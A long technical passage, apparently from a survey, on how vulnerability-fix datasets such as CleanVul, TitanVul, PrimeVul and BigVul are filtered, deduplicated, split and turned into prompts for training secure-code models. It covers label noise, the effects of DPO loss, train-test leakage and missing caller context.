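CleanVul took its commits from a search of 127,063 GitHub repositories. Most had no NVD entry, so it could not rely on a rule like NVDCHECK. Instead, it filtered 43,029 changed functions in two steps. First, simple rules removed changes to tests, which they recognised from file and function names. Then GPT-4 read the old and new versions of each remaining function, along with the commit message and the other functions in the commit, and scored the change from 0 (unrelated to fixing a vulnerability) to 4 (clearly a fix).

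To measure the effect, Li, Zhang and colleagues judged a random sample of 487 changes by hand. The table gives the results for different minimum scores:

| Minimum score | Changes kept | Correct in the sample |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 43,029 | 28.7% |
| 1 | 26,518 | 43.1% |
| 2 | 16,277 | 57.7% |
| 3 | 8,198 | 90.6% |
| 4 | 6,368 | 97.3% |

The main version uses a minimum score of 3. The rules about tests matter, because without them only 76.5% of the changes at this level are real fixes. In a separate test on 775 changes, the filter's F1 score, which accounts for both false alarms and missed fixes, fell from 82.2% to 77.6% when the input to GPT-4 left out the other functions in the commit. Those functions probably help because a function that has merely gained a parameter is easier to recognise next to the function that needed it. Leaving out the commit message lowered F1 by only about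 one point.

The 90.6% figure comes only from the part of the sample that passed the filter, probably about 90 changes, so its margin of error is again several percentage points. It also applies only to the version with 8,198 changes. The copy of CleanVul that went into TitanVul has 42,063 pairs, more than the number of changes that scored 1 or higher in this table, so it can't be assumed that 90% of those pairs are real fixes.

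The sample also allows a rough estimate of how many real fixes the filter removes. If 28.7% of the original changes were real fixes, there were about 12,300 of them, and the filtered set contains about 7,400. By this estimate, GPT-4 and the test rules removed two in five real fixes. Newer models may do better, although among those that Li, Zhang and colleagues compared, the original GPT-4 had a higher F1 score (82.2%) than the more recent GPT-4o (74.7%).

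Filtering by language model probably loses the less obvious fixes and favours those that look like security fixes. A language model will readily recognise a change that replaces a hand-built SQL query with a safe one, but is less likely to recognise a one-character correction to a buffer-size calculation. A model about as capable as the filter may have less to learn from the fixes that remain, though it could still write flaws that it recognises.

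Li and colleagues, a largely overlapping team, went a step further with TitanVul and used three language-model agents instead of one:

1. The auditor reads the diff, the commit message and the CWE label, and decides whether the change is a real fix. It has to point to evidence in the code.
2. The critic looks for mistakes in the auditor's reasoning, such as weak evidence or something that the auditor overlooked.
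3. The consensus agent weighs both opinions and gives a score from 0 to 3 for how likely the change is to be a security fix.

The agents also applied a stricter criterion than CleanVul's filter. Each pair had to be self-contained, meaning that a reader could understand the fix from the function, the commit message and the CWE label alone.

The agents made only a small part of the cut from 304,726 pairs to 38,863. Removing repeated, unchanged and contradictory pairs within each source had already reduced the total to 100,745, and merging the sources removed more duplicates before the agents started work. The 92% correctness that Li and colleagues report is for BenchVul, a smaller test set from the same project, not for TitanVul. BenchVul's pairs also went through a human review, in which seven researchers looked at 275 of them and approved 253. TitanVul's pairs had no such review because there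 were too many.

A critic should catch careless errors, but it will catch fewer of the errors that language models have in common. If neither the first model nor the critic can recognize that a function is unsafe, the critic won't flag the mistake. The CWE label and the commit message could also mislead all three agents, for instance if a programmer described an ordinary bug as a security problem.

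The requirement that fixes be self-contained is hard to meet if it is read strictly. Risse and colleagues examined the 151 functions in their audit that really were vulnerable, and concluded that none could be recognised as vulnerable without information from outside the function. For example, one function divides by a number it receives from its caller. It crashes if the number is zero, but the caller may already have ruled that out. The BenchVul reviewers approved 253 pairs, so they must have applied a looser standard, in which a fix is self-contained if it makes sense on its own. This standard is probably more useful for preference training, because checking for zero before dividing is a reasonable habit whether or not the caller has done it.

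SafeCoder's CodeQL check avoids some of these difficulties by testing the code itself, within the limits described earlier.

### What a mislabeled pair teaches

A preference loss has no information about security, so any difference between the two answers can give the chosen one its lead. Suppose that the programmer who lengthened the RSA key had also renamed a variable:

```diff
-    key = RSA.generate(bits=1024)
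-    return key
+    rsa_key = RSA.generate(bits=2048)
+    return rsa_key
```

The model can now reduce the loss by making 2048 more likely than 1024 or by making `rsa_key` more likely than `key`. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so doubling the odds of the new name increases the preferred answer's lead over the rejected one exactly as much as doubling the odds of the longer key. In practice, training will do some of both. The more unrelated edits a pair contains, the smaller the share of the training that goes into the fix.

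Restricting the loss to the changed tokens does not solve this. A changed-token mask removes the text that is the same in both versions, but it keeps both the new variable name and the key length, because both changed.

If a pair contains no vulnerability fix, whatever the model learns from it is irrelevant to security. The model learns to prefer one folder name from the commit that renamed a licence folder, and it learns a rule of the game from the SiegeWar pair. One such pair among thousands does little harm, and some of the effects will cancel out, as when one programmer shortens variable names and another lengthens them.

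Systematic differences are more worrying because they do not cancel out. The chosen answer is always the later version of the code, which tends to use newer libraries, and functions changed to accommodate a fix often have an extra parameter. A model trained on many such pairs could learn to prefer recent-looking or longer code. A researcher who measured only how well it separated chosen from rejected answers would see steady progress, even though the code it generated might be no more secure than before.

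Some evidence suggests that models do learn from wrong labels in this way, although it comes from vulnerability detection. Croft and colleagues trained a detector called LineVul on BigVul and tested it on 70 functions they had checked by hand and kept out of the training data. BigVul labels all 70 as vulnerable, so every alarm the detector raised was correct by those labels. With the corrected labels, its precision (the share of alarms that are correct) fell by 50%. Since 54.3% of the functions really were vulnerable, a detector that raised alarms at random would have done about as well. LineVul had learned to predict BigVul's labels, but it could not tell which of the functions labeled vulnerable really were. The same thing happened with the other two noisy datasets they tested, Devign and D2A.

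### Curated against uncurated pairs

The most direct test for code generation is an experiment by He and Vechev. To find out whether their manual selection had been worth the effort, they trained a second model on all 15,207 pairs from the commits in their three source corpora. This set included the 803 pairs they had selected and was about 19 times as large, and training took about 19 times as long. Both models started from CodeGen with 2.7 billion parameters and used the same training method and settings.

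The model trained on the 803 selected pairs wrote secure code more often in scenarios covering the nine CWEs, and it also did better on HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems unrelated to security. The larger set included the smaller one, so the 14,404 extra pairs undid part of the improvement from the selected pairs. The HumanEval result fits the explanation above, since a model that has learned arbitrary edits from thousands of commits will probably write worse code in general.

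This is good evidence for selecting pairs, but it does not isolate the effect of wrong labels. He and Vechev also removed correct fixes that were too specific to one project, which may account for some of the benefit. The mix of languages differed too, with almost half of the selected programs in Python and most of CrossVul and BigVul in C or C++. Eight of the 18 test scenarios are in Python. The settings had also been chosen for the smaller set, and a training run 19 times as long might have needed different ones.

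The experiment also used the paper's own training method instead of DPO. That method includes a term that keeps the model close to its original behaviour on unchanged code, which should limit the damage from bad pairs. DPO has no separate protection for unchanged code, so noise could do more harm under DPO, but this experiment can't show whether it does. A more precise test would keep the number of pairs, the languages and the CWEs fixed, and replace a growing share of the correct pairs with mislabeled ones from the same commits.

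## Duplicated, empty and contradictory pairs

Checking a label takes an expert, but a program can find some other defects just by comparing text. Li and colleagues looked for three of them in the seven corpora that went into TitanVul:

- A repeated pair occurs more than once, with the same old version and the same new version each time.
- An identical pair has the same code before and after the fix, so the chosen and rejected answers are the same.
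- A conflicting pair has an old version that matches the new version of another pair, so the same code is rejected in one pair and chosen in the other.

They deleted all spaces, tabs and line breaks before comparing, so that layout differences could not hide a match. They then removed the three defects in this order. Each percentage in the table is a share of the pairs remaining at that step. VulnPatchPairs consists of pairs from Devign.

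| Corpus | Pairs at the start | Repeated | Identical | Conflicting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | 188,635 | 161 (0.1%) | 177,842 (94.4%) | 351 (3.3%) |
| CVEfixes | 41,829 | 22,582 (54.0%) | 1,518 (7.9%) | 494 (2.8%) |
| DiverseVul | 14,484 | 8 (0.1%) | 502 (3.5%) | 10 (0.1%) |
| VulnPatchPairs | 11,743 | 0 | 366 (3.1%) | 117 (1.0%) |
| SafeCoder plus He and Vechev's set | 1,268 | 16 (1.3%) | 13 (1.0%) | 1 (0.1%) |
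| PrimeVul | 4,704 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| CleanVul | 42,063 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Nearly all the losses come from repeated pairs in CVEfixes and identical pairs in BigVul. Conflicts are rare everywhere.

Deleting whitespace is safe in C, where layout has no effect on what a program does. In Python, indentation decides which lines belong to an `if`, so the same step can erase a real fix:

```diff
 if user.is_admin:
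     log_access(user)
-delete_account(name)
+    delete_account(name)
```

The old version lets anyone delete the account, and the new one lets only administrators do so. The two differ only in whitespace. A few of the "identical" pairs in CVEfixes and SafeCoder, which both include Python, could therefore be good ones.

### Why most BigVul rows are identical

Nearly all of BigVul's identical rows are functions that the fix commits did not touch, so the BigVul figure does not mean that 94% of its fixes are empty. The counts fit this explanation closely, since *MegaVul* reports 177,736 non-vulnerable functions in BigVul and Li and colleagues found 177,842 identical rows.

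The identical rows outnumber the non-vulnerable ones by 106, so at least 106 functions labelled vulnerable also have two identical versions. Some of these edits may have changed only the layout. *Dataflow Analysis-Inspired Deep Learning for Efficient Vulnerability Detection* (2022) describes a cleaning step that drops BigVul functions labelled vulnerable if no line was added or removed.

A program that turned every BigVul row into a preference pair would get about 17 identical pairs for each usable one. Two conditions prevent this:

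```python
def squash(code):
    return "".join(code.split())   # safe for C and C++

pairs = [row for row in rows
         if row["vul"] == 1
         and squash(row["func_before"]) != squash(row["func_after"])]
```

The `vul` flag excludes the functions that the commit did not touch, and the text comparison catches the remaining hundred or so. The rows are worth recounting for each download, since one unofficial copy of BigVul on Hugging Face has 217,007 rows, about 28,000 more than the version in the table.

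### What each defect does under a preference loss

Li and colleagues trained detectors, so the effects on preference training have to be derived from the loss. The DPO loss for a pair is −log σ(*m*), where σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The margin *m* measures how far training has moved the model towards the chosen answer and away from the rejected one.

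If the two answers are identical, the model gives them the same probability, whatever its weights are. The margin is always zero and the loss is always log 2, or about 0.693. Any change to the weights would affect both answers equally, so the gradient, which the training algorithm uses to update the weights, is also zero and the model learns nothing from the pair.

Identical pairs still do indirect damage. In unfiltered BigVul data, a batch of 32 pairs would contain fewer than two real ones on average, so each update would depend on very little evidence. Even if the model learned every real pair perfectly, the average loss could not fall below 0.654, and a researcher might conclude that the training had failed. Under supervised fine-tuning the damage is direct, because the model would imitate the unchanged functions, and about 94% of its examples would have nothing to do with a repair.

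Pairs whose two sides differ only in formatting are worse for DPO than pairs whose sides are identical, because training can increase their margin. The model then learns to prefer one formatting style.

A pair that occurs *k* times adds *k* equal terms to the total loss, so it has *k* times the influence of a pair that occurs once. This influence shrinks as the model learns the pair, because each term's gradient is proportional to σ(−*m*), where *m* is the pair's margin. But ten copies of a pair with a margin of 2 still have a combined weight of about 1.2, compared with 0.5 for a single pair that the model has not started to learn.

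In CVEfixes, each distinct pair occurs 2.2 times on average. This repetition is harmful because it is uneven; if every pair occurred equally often, the effect would only be like training for longer. SafeCoder's deliberate copies at least give rare flaws more weight in training, whereas accidental copies favor whatever the collection process happened to pick up several times.

Conflicting pairs can take two forms, with different effects, and one is a reversal. For example, a project might raise its RSA key from 1024 to 2048 bits and later change it back, with both commits entering the corpus as fixes. If the prompt is the same, the two pairs have margins of *m* and −*m*, and their combined loss is lowest when *m* is zero, which leaves the model with the preference it had before training. If one direction has three copies and the other has one, the loss is lowest at a margin of log 3, so the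 model favors the majority direction, but only by a limited amount.

The other form is a chain, in which a later commit improves on an earlier fix. Suppose the project first went from 512 to 1024 bits and then from 1024 to 2048. The 1024-bit function is the chosen answer in the first pair and the rejected answer in the second. A detector would get contradictory labels for it, but the pairs don't conflict under a preference loss, because both fit a ranking of 2048 over 1024 over 512. At the start of training, the two pairs' effects on the 1024-bit version cancel out, leaving a preference for 2048 over 512.

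Li and colleagues' rule removes both forms, which makes sense for detection. For preference training, it also discards some good pairs. The second step in a chain may be especially useful because it contains what the first programmer missed. But there are only 973 conflicts in total, so the loss is small.

A different dataset on Hugging Face lists `init_evalarg`, a short function from the text editor Vim, twice under CVE-2022-2889. The code is the same both times, but one row is labelled "benign" and the other "vulnerable". The rows contradict each other as training data for a detector. If they were joined into a preference pair, the pair would be empty and have no effect under DPO, because its two sides would be identical.

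### Where copies and conflicts come from

Many duplicates are the same fix recorded more than once. According to *MegaVul*, this commonly happens because several CVEs cite one commit, or because a project applies one patch to several branches (parallel versions of its code), which gives each copy a different commit identifier. Shared commits can easily produce repeats in CVEfixes, where a query that joins functions to CVEs returns a function once for every CVE its commit fixed.

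Errors in the records also create duplicates. *A Function-level Dataset of Vulnerable and Fixed Source Code* (Viszkok and Hegedűs, 2026) describes JsVul, a JavaScript and TypeScript corpus merged from seven sources. Some sources listed the same commit under the old and new names of a renamed repository. In one case, two entries differed only because one commit identifier was missing some characters. Viszkok and Hegedűs looked up every commit through GitHub to get its full identifier and current project name, then checked 97 suspected duplicates by hand and merged 87 of them.

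Code is also repetitive in itself. Croft and colleagues examined 30 groups of similar functions from each of their four datasets, and found three main causes in the real-world ones:

- the corpus contained several versions of a function from different dates;
- a file contained a family of small functions that were nearly the same, such as one to start a process and one to stop it;
- programmers had copied a function and renamed it for use elsewhere.

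Among the datasets examined, D2A had the most duplication, with an average of 57 duplicates for each distinct function. D2A takes its labels from a static analyser's warnings before and after bug fixes, and a function could enter the dataset once for every line that the analyser flagged. Two of its six projects, FFmpeg and Libav, were also forks (separate continuations) of the same code.

Contradictory labels often come from flaws that were still unknown at the time of an earlier fix. In BigVul, a function that a fix commit leaves unchanged gets the label "non-vulnerable". If someone later reports a flaw in that function, the same code enters the corpus again as vulnerable. In Devign, the usual cause was a fix the creators recognised on one branch but not on another. Croft and colleagues found no conflicting label for 99.9% of the entries in BigVul and 99.1% in Devign, but for only 53.1%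 in D2A.

These figures understate the problem, since a hidden flaw causes a visible conflict only if somebody finds it. Hidden flaws affect preference training less than detection, because preference training does not use the untouched functions.

### Hashing and what it misses

The usual way to find copies is to compute a hash, a short fingerprint that is the same whenever the text is the same. Ding and colleagues used this procedure for PrimeVul:

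1. Take the old and new versions of every function that a commit changed, and strip out spaces, tabs and line breaks.
2. Compute the hash of each version. If the two hashes are equal, discard the function as unchanged.
3. Pool the remaining functions from all the source corpora and go through them one by one, keeping a list of the hashes so far. Skip any function whose hash is already on the list.
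4. Apply the labelling rules, merge the results and remove duplicates again in the same way.

Stripping whitespace before hashing helps catch duplicates. DiverseVul also removed duplicates by hash, but without stripping whitespace, and Ding and colleagues still found copies of 3.3% of its vulnerable test functions in the training data.

Hashing is fast but misses duplicates that differ by even one character. If a programmer copies the RSA function and renames `key` to `rsa_key`, the copy gets a different hash. So does a copy with an extra comment, or a function with an additional compiler setting on one branch. *MegaVul* gives the last case as an example of duplicates its own filters can miss.

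Viszkok and Hegedűs went further in JsVul by removing comments and using ESLint and Prettier to give all the code the same style and layout. The restyling alone reduced the number of functions labelled vulnerable from 10,440 to 9,632, so roughly 8% of the original "fixes" had probably changed only the style. This method would still keep pairs that differ only in variable names.

Looser matching finds more copies. Croft and colleagues used a tool that also matches functions that differ in some names, values or statements, and found a near-copy for 17% of the functions in BigVul. Li and colleagues looked for exact repeats of whole pairs and removed only 0.1%.

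But looser matching is risky for this data because a vulnerable function and its repaired version are usually nearly identical. The two RSA functions differ in a single number, and a tool that ignores such differences would delete one of them as a duplicate. Croft and colleagues avoided this by comparing only functions with the same label. For preference pairs, it is safer to compare whole pairs.

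Removing duplicate functions can also break up pairs. In the chain from 512 to 2048 bits, the 1024-bit function belongs to two pairs, but PrimeVul's third step keeps it only once. Similarly, when the same function appears as both vulnerable and fixed, JsVul keeps the vulnerable copy. This is a cautious choice for a detector, but it can leave the earlier pair without its chosen answer. JsVul ends up with 2,039 vulnerable functions but only 1,342 complete pairs, although partners can also be missing for other reasons, such as fixes that delete the function.

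### Leakage between training and test data

Copies also cause a problem when a researcher splits a corpus into training and test data, because the model can label a test function correctly by remembering it from training. Ding and colleagues found that 18.9% of the vulnerable test functions in CVEfixes and 12.7% of those in BigVul had copies in the training data that were identical except for layout.

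The BigVul figure seems inconsistent with the 0.1% of repeated pairs in the table. The figures differ partly because Ding and colleagues looked for repeated single functions under any label, while Li and colleagues counted a pair as repeated only if both versions matched. The two teams may also have used different copies of BigVul.

Yadav and Wilson (2025), in *R+R*, measured how much a result can be inflated when test samples leak into the training data. They retrained VulRepair, a model that receives a flawed function and writes the repair, on its original mixture of BigVul and CVEfixes. The two corpora share many fixes, and 796 of the 1,615 distinct test samples were also in the training data. Averaged over six training runs, the model reproduced the programmer's fix exactly in 40.4% of cases with the leak, 8.9% after the shared samples were removed from the training data, and 13.2% when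 they were removed from the test data instead.

A rough calculation from these numbers suggests that the model reproduced about two thirds of the leaked fixes. Exact matching counts a correct repair as wrong if the wording differs, so 8.9% probably understates the model's ability. Exact matching also favors memorization more than most measures do. But of these experiments, this one is the closest to code generation, because the model had to write code, not just judge it.

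The effect of copies on detection depends heavily on the corpus. Croft and colleagues tested the detector LineVul with and without near-copies shared between training and test data. They scored it by the Matthews correlation coefficient, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

| Dataset | Functions with no near-copy | Score with copies | Score without | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | 83.0% | 0.830 | 0.829 | 0.0% |
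| Devign | 89.9% | 0.284 | 0.244 | 13.9% |
| Juliet | 16.3% | 0.909 | 0.814 | 10.4% |
| D2A | 2.1% | 0.774 | 0.141 | 81.7% |

Without copies, LineVul found only 4.9% of the vulnerable functions in D2A, down from 63%. The amount of duplication doesn't predict the drop very well, since Juliet has far more copies than Devign but LineVul's score fell less on it. LineVul's score on BigVul held steady, but given its failure on the corrected labels, it must have relied on some pattern other than the flaws themselves, which removing copies did not affect.

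Contradictory labels also did the most harm in D2A. LineVul trained on the full dataset classified every function as safe and scored 0, but it scored 0.748 once the conflicts were removed. Removing them from BigVul raised the score only from 0.826 to 0.833. A preference loss should not fail in this way, because opposed pairs cancel each other out and the other pairs still train the model normally.

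Removing exact copies does not stop leakage through shared commits. Ding and colleagues describe a commit to QEMU, a program that simulates computers, that made the same repair to several functions with the same flaw. A random split put some of those functions in the training data and others in the test data. No two had the same hash, but a model that had learned one repair had in effect learned them all. Keeping everything from one commit in the same part of the split prevents this. PrimeVul does so, and its labelling rules leave few such groups anyway, with 6,968 vulnerable functions from 6,827 commits.

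*Graph Is the Verifier* (2026), which trains detectors on PrimeVul, more strictly keeps only one function per commit and puts each project entirely in the training, validation or test data. Splitting by project also prevents a model from benefiting from a project's habits, such as the tcpdump macro for checking packet lengths.

Different corpora can also share pairs, so testing on a second corpus doesn't guarantee that the test is independent of the training data. Li and colleagues found that 69.8% of PrimeVul's pairs are also in DiverseVul, one of its sources. A model trained on DiverseVul and tested on PrimeVul would have trained on most of the test pairs. CVEfixes contains 27.2% of PrimeVul's pairs and 22.1% of those in the combined SafeCoder set. These figures count only pairs that match exactly apart from layout, so the real overlap is probably larger.

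Random splits are also unrealistic because a model can train on later fixes and be tested on earlier ones. If a corpus stores the two versions of a function separately, a random split can even put the repaired version in the training data and the vulnerable one in the test data. Splitting by date addresses this. Ding and colleagues sorted PrimeVul by commit date and used the oldest 80% for training, the next 10% for validation and the newest 10% for testing. Viszkok and Hegedűs used the same proportions for JsVul but sorted by publication date.

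A date split probably helps mainly by preventing leaks, because vulnerable code itself seems to change slowly. Croft and colleagues trained LineVul on the oldest 40% of each real-world dataset and tested it on five successively later portions. Its scores did not fall significantly as the test data got newer.

A date split still lets some copies through. If a project applies an old fix to another branch two years later, the original can end up in the training data and the copy in the test data, and hashing can miss the match if the branches differ even slightly. The split also applies only to the fine-tuning data, so it can't remove test functions from the public code used for pretraining.

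## Supplying the prompt and the missing context

A fix commit supplies two answers but no prompt, so researchers have to add one. The table shows what four methods would give the model for the RSA pair. The instruction in the second row is real, and the other rows are illustrations.

| Method | What the model receives | What it has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Code prefix (SVEN, 2023) | The function up to `bits=` | That the next number should be 2048 |
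| Neutral instruction (SafeCoder, 2024) | "Write a Python function that generates an RSA key." | The whole function, including a safe key length |
| Risky request (Vul2Safe, 2026) | A request for an RSA key "as fast as possible" | That speed does not justify a short key |
| Revision episode (2026) | A neutral instruction and a function that already contains `bits=1024` | That the code is unsafe, which part to replace, and with what |

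A prompt leaks the answer if it includes details of the fix that an ordinary user would not give, such as a required key length of 2048 bits.

### Code as its own prompt

SVEN, He and Vechev's training method, uses no written instruction. The security terms in its loss apply only to the tokens that the fix changed, so all the code before a changed token serves as the prompt for that token. This suits code-completion tools, which continue whatever the programmer has typed.

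The model also needs an input that indicates which version to produce. SVEN learns two short sequences of numbers, one for secure code and one for insecure code, and feeds one into the model ahead of the text. When He and Vechev replaced these sequences with plain comments such as "The following code is secure", the comments had no effect on the original model. After they fine-tuned the whole model with the comments in place, it still did not follow them, and it lost its ability to write working code.

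One training pair is a Python function called `html_content`, which fetches text and turns it into part of a web page. The fix passes the text through `markupsafe.escape`, which makes any scripts in it harmless. The only context the model gets before the changed code is the function's name and `content =`. Nothing in the function shows where the text comes from, so the model has to guess that it may come from an untrusted user.

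A code prefix can leak the answer when a fix has several parts. Suppose a fix adds a `length` parameter at the top of a function and a check that uses it 20 lines later. A prompt that ends just before the check already contains the new parameter, which makes the check an obvious next step. A prompt from a user who starts with the old parameter list wouldn't contain that hint.

### Instructions that leave out security

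He et al. asked GPT-4 to write SafeCoder's instructions in at most two sentences each, including the name of the programming language, and added the line "My life depends on the instruction being short and undetailed". The instructions average 24 tokens, while the programs average 367.

An instruction that short leaves most of the function unspecified, but the model also predicts each token from the answer so far, so the code that both versions share before the first edit works like SVEN's prefix. Once the model has reached `RSA.generate(bits=`, the instruction adds almost no information. The instruction matters most when the edit comes near the start of the function.

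In their tests, He and colleagues gave the model both an instruction and the opening lines of the answer. This made the results comparable with those of models that only complete code, but someone typing a request into a chat window supplies no opening lines.

Some tasks are impossible to describe without mentioning security. SafeCoder's test scenarios include saving a file with restricted access, escaping quotation marks and setting a minimum version of TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic. An instruction to save a file with restricted access hints at the fix, but leaving out the restriction would describe a different task.

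The opposite mistake is to describe the insecure design as the function's purpose. Suppose GPT-4 summarises a database function as "builds an SQL command by joining strings". The secure version passes input values to the database separately, so it doesn't fit the instruction, and training on the pair rewards the model for ignoring what the user asked for.

A hint in the prompt does not always lead a model to write secure code. Even naming and describing the relevant CWE raised the share of secure programs by only 2.7 to 7.7 percentage points for the four models that He and colleagues tested without security training. In one of He and Vechev's scenarios, the prompt includes a comment with the instruction to get a value from a three-item list only if the index is in bounds. The original model often checked that the index was below 3 but not that it was non-negative. Hints probably matter more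 during training, because a model that sees the flaw named in every example can learn to be careful only when the flaw is named.

### Vul2Safe's risky requests

Quan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Generate Secure Code via Token-Level Rewards*, argue that standardised instructions are too unlike the requests that developers make. Their Vul2Safe pipeline starts from 3,289 PrimeVul samples covering 14 CWEs and works as follows:

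1. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, rewrites the vulnerable function. It receives the commit message, the CWE and the description of the CVE, and has to keep the function's name and parameters and edit as little as possible.
2. A language model reviews the result for syntax errors and for the one CWE in question. The repair can go through several rounds.
3. CodeQL analyses the repairs, and people check a sample of them.
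4. DeepSeek-R1 writes the prompts. Some build an unsafe pattern into an ordinary request for a feature. Others give the model a harmless opening of a function and leave it to continue into risky territory.

The secure answer therefore comes from a language model, DeepSeek-R1, rather than from the project's developers. This avoids tangled commits, where a fix is mixed with renamed variables and other cleanup. But the parameters have to stay the same, which rules out any repair that needs a new one, such as the size of a buffer.

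The prompts are meant to leave the danger unstated, so that the model has to notice it itself. The example generation prompt in the paper's appendix is much more direct. It asks for a "secure version" of a function from PHP's source code that looks up the status of a network connection, and it names CWE-918 (server-side request forgery), in which an attacker makes a server send requests to a destination of the attacker's choice. It also specifies that the function should return -1 if either input is null. A model can write those null checks just by following the specification, and they may be the wrong lesson anyway, because they do not prevent server-side request forgery.

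The same prompt also explains where PHP stores the connection data and names `zend_fstat()`, the internal function that retrieves the status. A model could hardly write a version that fits into PHP without these details. The difficulty is to describe a function's surroundings in this much detail without also listing its safety checks.

The finished dataset, PrimeVul+, contains 2,500 tasks. The model first learns by imitation to detect and repair flaws. It then learns to write secure functions from the generation prompts, using rewards assigned to individual tokens.

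### Revision episodes

Yang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Autoregressive, Yet Revisable*, use the vulnerable function as the starting text. They train a model to correct its code while it is still writing. In the RSA example, the model would write the line with the 1024-bit key and then produce a special marker to start a revision. It would copy the unsafe code, write the replacement and continue the function. A separate program makes the substitution, so the user sees only the corrected version.

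The training examples come from CVE fixes in nine public sources. Yang and colleagues gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro both versions of the code in each pair and had it write an instruction. They prohibited any mention of security, bounds checking, memory safety or the repair, and checked a random subset by hand. Their main set contains 1,022 examples from commits that changed one function in one place. A looser set, which allows up to five functions and five changes in each, has 3,439 examples but only increases the number of CWEs covered from 105 to 115.

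A revision episode gives the model more information than the other three methods do, because the model can examine the insecure code. The task is therefore closer to detection and repair than to writing secure code at the first attempt. The examples can also leak the answer, since every CVE example contains a flaw and a model trained only on these could learn to announce a revision whenever it writes C. To prevent this, Yang and colleagues mixed in ordinary programming examples that need no revision, and removed any that discussed vulnerabilities.

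The precaution only partly worked. Of the 40 revisions they inspected from the trained model, a third were unrelated to security and mostly just reorganised the code.

They also trained a model on the same data to write the repaired function directly, without the revision steps. Its share of secure programs was 7.3 percentage points lower in C and 5.3 points lower in C++. The way a pair is presented can therefore make a considerable difference, but the direct version also left out the insecure code, so the comparison cannot separate the benefit of the new format from the benefit of training on both versions.

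### When the right answer depends on the caller

Even a perfect instruction describes only one function, and the reason for a fix often lies in another. Consider this C function, which returns one score from a list:

```diff
 int get_score(const int *scores, int count, int i) {
+    if (i < 0 || i >= count)
+        return -1;
     return scores[i];
 }
```

Whether the old version is vulnerable depends on the code that calls it. If a program reads `i` from a network message and passes it on unchecked, an attacker can read memory beyond the list, and the new check prevents this. But the only caller might be a loop like this one:

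```c
for (int i = 0; i < count; i++)
    total += get_score(scores, count, i);
```

Here `i` can never be out of range, so the check is redundant. Because the prompt and both answers are the same in the two cases, the model can't distinguish them and can only learn whichever preference is more common in the data. Fix corpora contain many commits that add a check and few that remove an unnecessary one, so the model will probably learn to add a check every time.

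For bounds checks, that is a fairly safe habit. It adds a little running time, and it causes bugs mainly when the function reports the problem in a way its callers don't handle. For instance, if `get_score` returns -1 to report an error, -1 might also be a valid score.

Other repairs do harm when a model applies them everywhere. If another function has already escaped the text in `html_content`, escaping it again puts stray symbols on the page. Freeing a block of memory can be the right repair if no other code frees it, but if the caller also frees it, the double free is itself a vulnerability. For these flaws, a pair without its context can teach a model to introduce bugs.

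In the audit by Risse and colleagues, all 151 vulnerable functions depended on outside information. Across the datasets, 43% to 52% depended on functions they called, and 40% to 47% on arguments their callers passed in. Global variables accounted for 2% to 10%, and type declarations and the execution environment for at most 3% each. The code of direct callers and callees would therefore probably explain a large majority of the flaws, although some arguments pass through several functions first.

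PrimeVul's rules keep the repair local, but the reason for it can still lie outside the function. *Beyond Function-Level Analysis* (2026) describes two PrimeVul fixes that look very simple within the function. In both cases, a model given only the function cannot determine whether the code is vulnerable.

Missing context also affects fixes that use a project's own helpers, like the tcpdump macro. If the prompt included the macro's definition, the same pair could teach a model to look for a safety check that the project already provides.

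### Long functions and truncation

Some of the context that a function does contain can get lost because of its length. The functions in He and Vechev's set vary a great deal by type of flaw:

| Flaw | Main language | Average lines |
|---|---|---|
| SQL injection (CWE-89) | Python | 18 |
| Command injection (CWE-78) | Python | 29 |
| Cross-site scripting (CWE-79) | Python | 33 |
| Path traversal (CWE-22) | Python and C/C++ | 59 |
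| Use of freed memory (CWE-416) | C/C++ | 112 |
| Integer overflow (CWE-190) | C/C++ | 128 |
| Null pointer dereference (CWE-476) | C/C++ | 174 |
| Out-of-bounds read (CWE-125) | C/C++ | 188 |
| Out-of-bounds write (CWE-787) | C/C++ | 199 |

He and Vechev set a maximum length of 1,024 tokens. At roughly ten tokens per line of C, that is about 100 lines, less than the average for all five memory and arithmetic flaws at the bottom of the table. Later projects allow more. Quan and colleagues allow 2,048 tokens in the first stage of training, and Yang and colleagues allow 4,096 for functions that average 1,018 tokens in their main set.

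A training program can either drop a function that exceeds the length limit or truncate it. Dropping long functions changes the mix of flaws, because it removes many memory errors and hardly any SQL injections. It would remove an especially large share of PrimeVul's paired subset, where long functions are overrepresented.

Cutting usually removes the end of the function. If the fix comes after the cut, the two answers become identical and the model learns nothing from the pair. If the fix comes before the cut, the model still learns from it, but a preference loss can also penalize harmless code. Suppose the fix adds a check of 15 tokens and both versions stop at token 1,024. The check pushes the last 15 harmless tokens out of the secure version, but the insecure version keeps them, so the loss treats them as part of the rejected answer. Cutting both versions at the same line of the original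 function avoids this.

Removing the beginning of the function instead would keep fixes that come late in it. But C functions usually declare their parameters and buffers at the top, so the model might have to learn a bounds check from code that doesn't show the buffer's size.

### Selecting self-contained pairs

One response to missing context is to keep only self-contained pairs. Li and colleagues wanted their test set, BenchVul, to have 50 such pairs for each of MITRE's 25 most dangerous weaknesses. They could not find enough real examples for some weaknesses, so they had language models write the rest.

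Some of these flaws, such as hard-coded credentials, are rare in the source data but easy to recognise within a function because the password is in the code. To recognise a missing permission check, however, a reader has to know whether the caller or the web framework has already checked the user's rights. Collecting more commits would add examples of hard-coded credentials but wouldn't supply this missing context, so a corpus of self-contained pairs will probably always contain few access-control flaws.

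There is some evidence that the selection improves detection. Li and colleagues trained UniXcoder, a small code model, on TitanVul, and it classified 76.7% of BenchVul's functions correctly, compared with 64.7% when they trained it on all seven source corpora combined, with duplicates removed. But the agents that filtered TitanVul also removed wrong labels, and BenchVul's pairs had to be self-contained too, which gives TitanVul an advantage in this test.

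The results for C and C++ alone suggest that correct labels may account for much of the gain. In those languages, UniXcoder scored 73.0% after training on TitanVul and 70.6% after training on PrimeVul, which has strict labelling rules but does not require pairs to be self-contained. The test had 230 pairs, so this gap could easily be due to chance.

### Adding context from the repository

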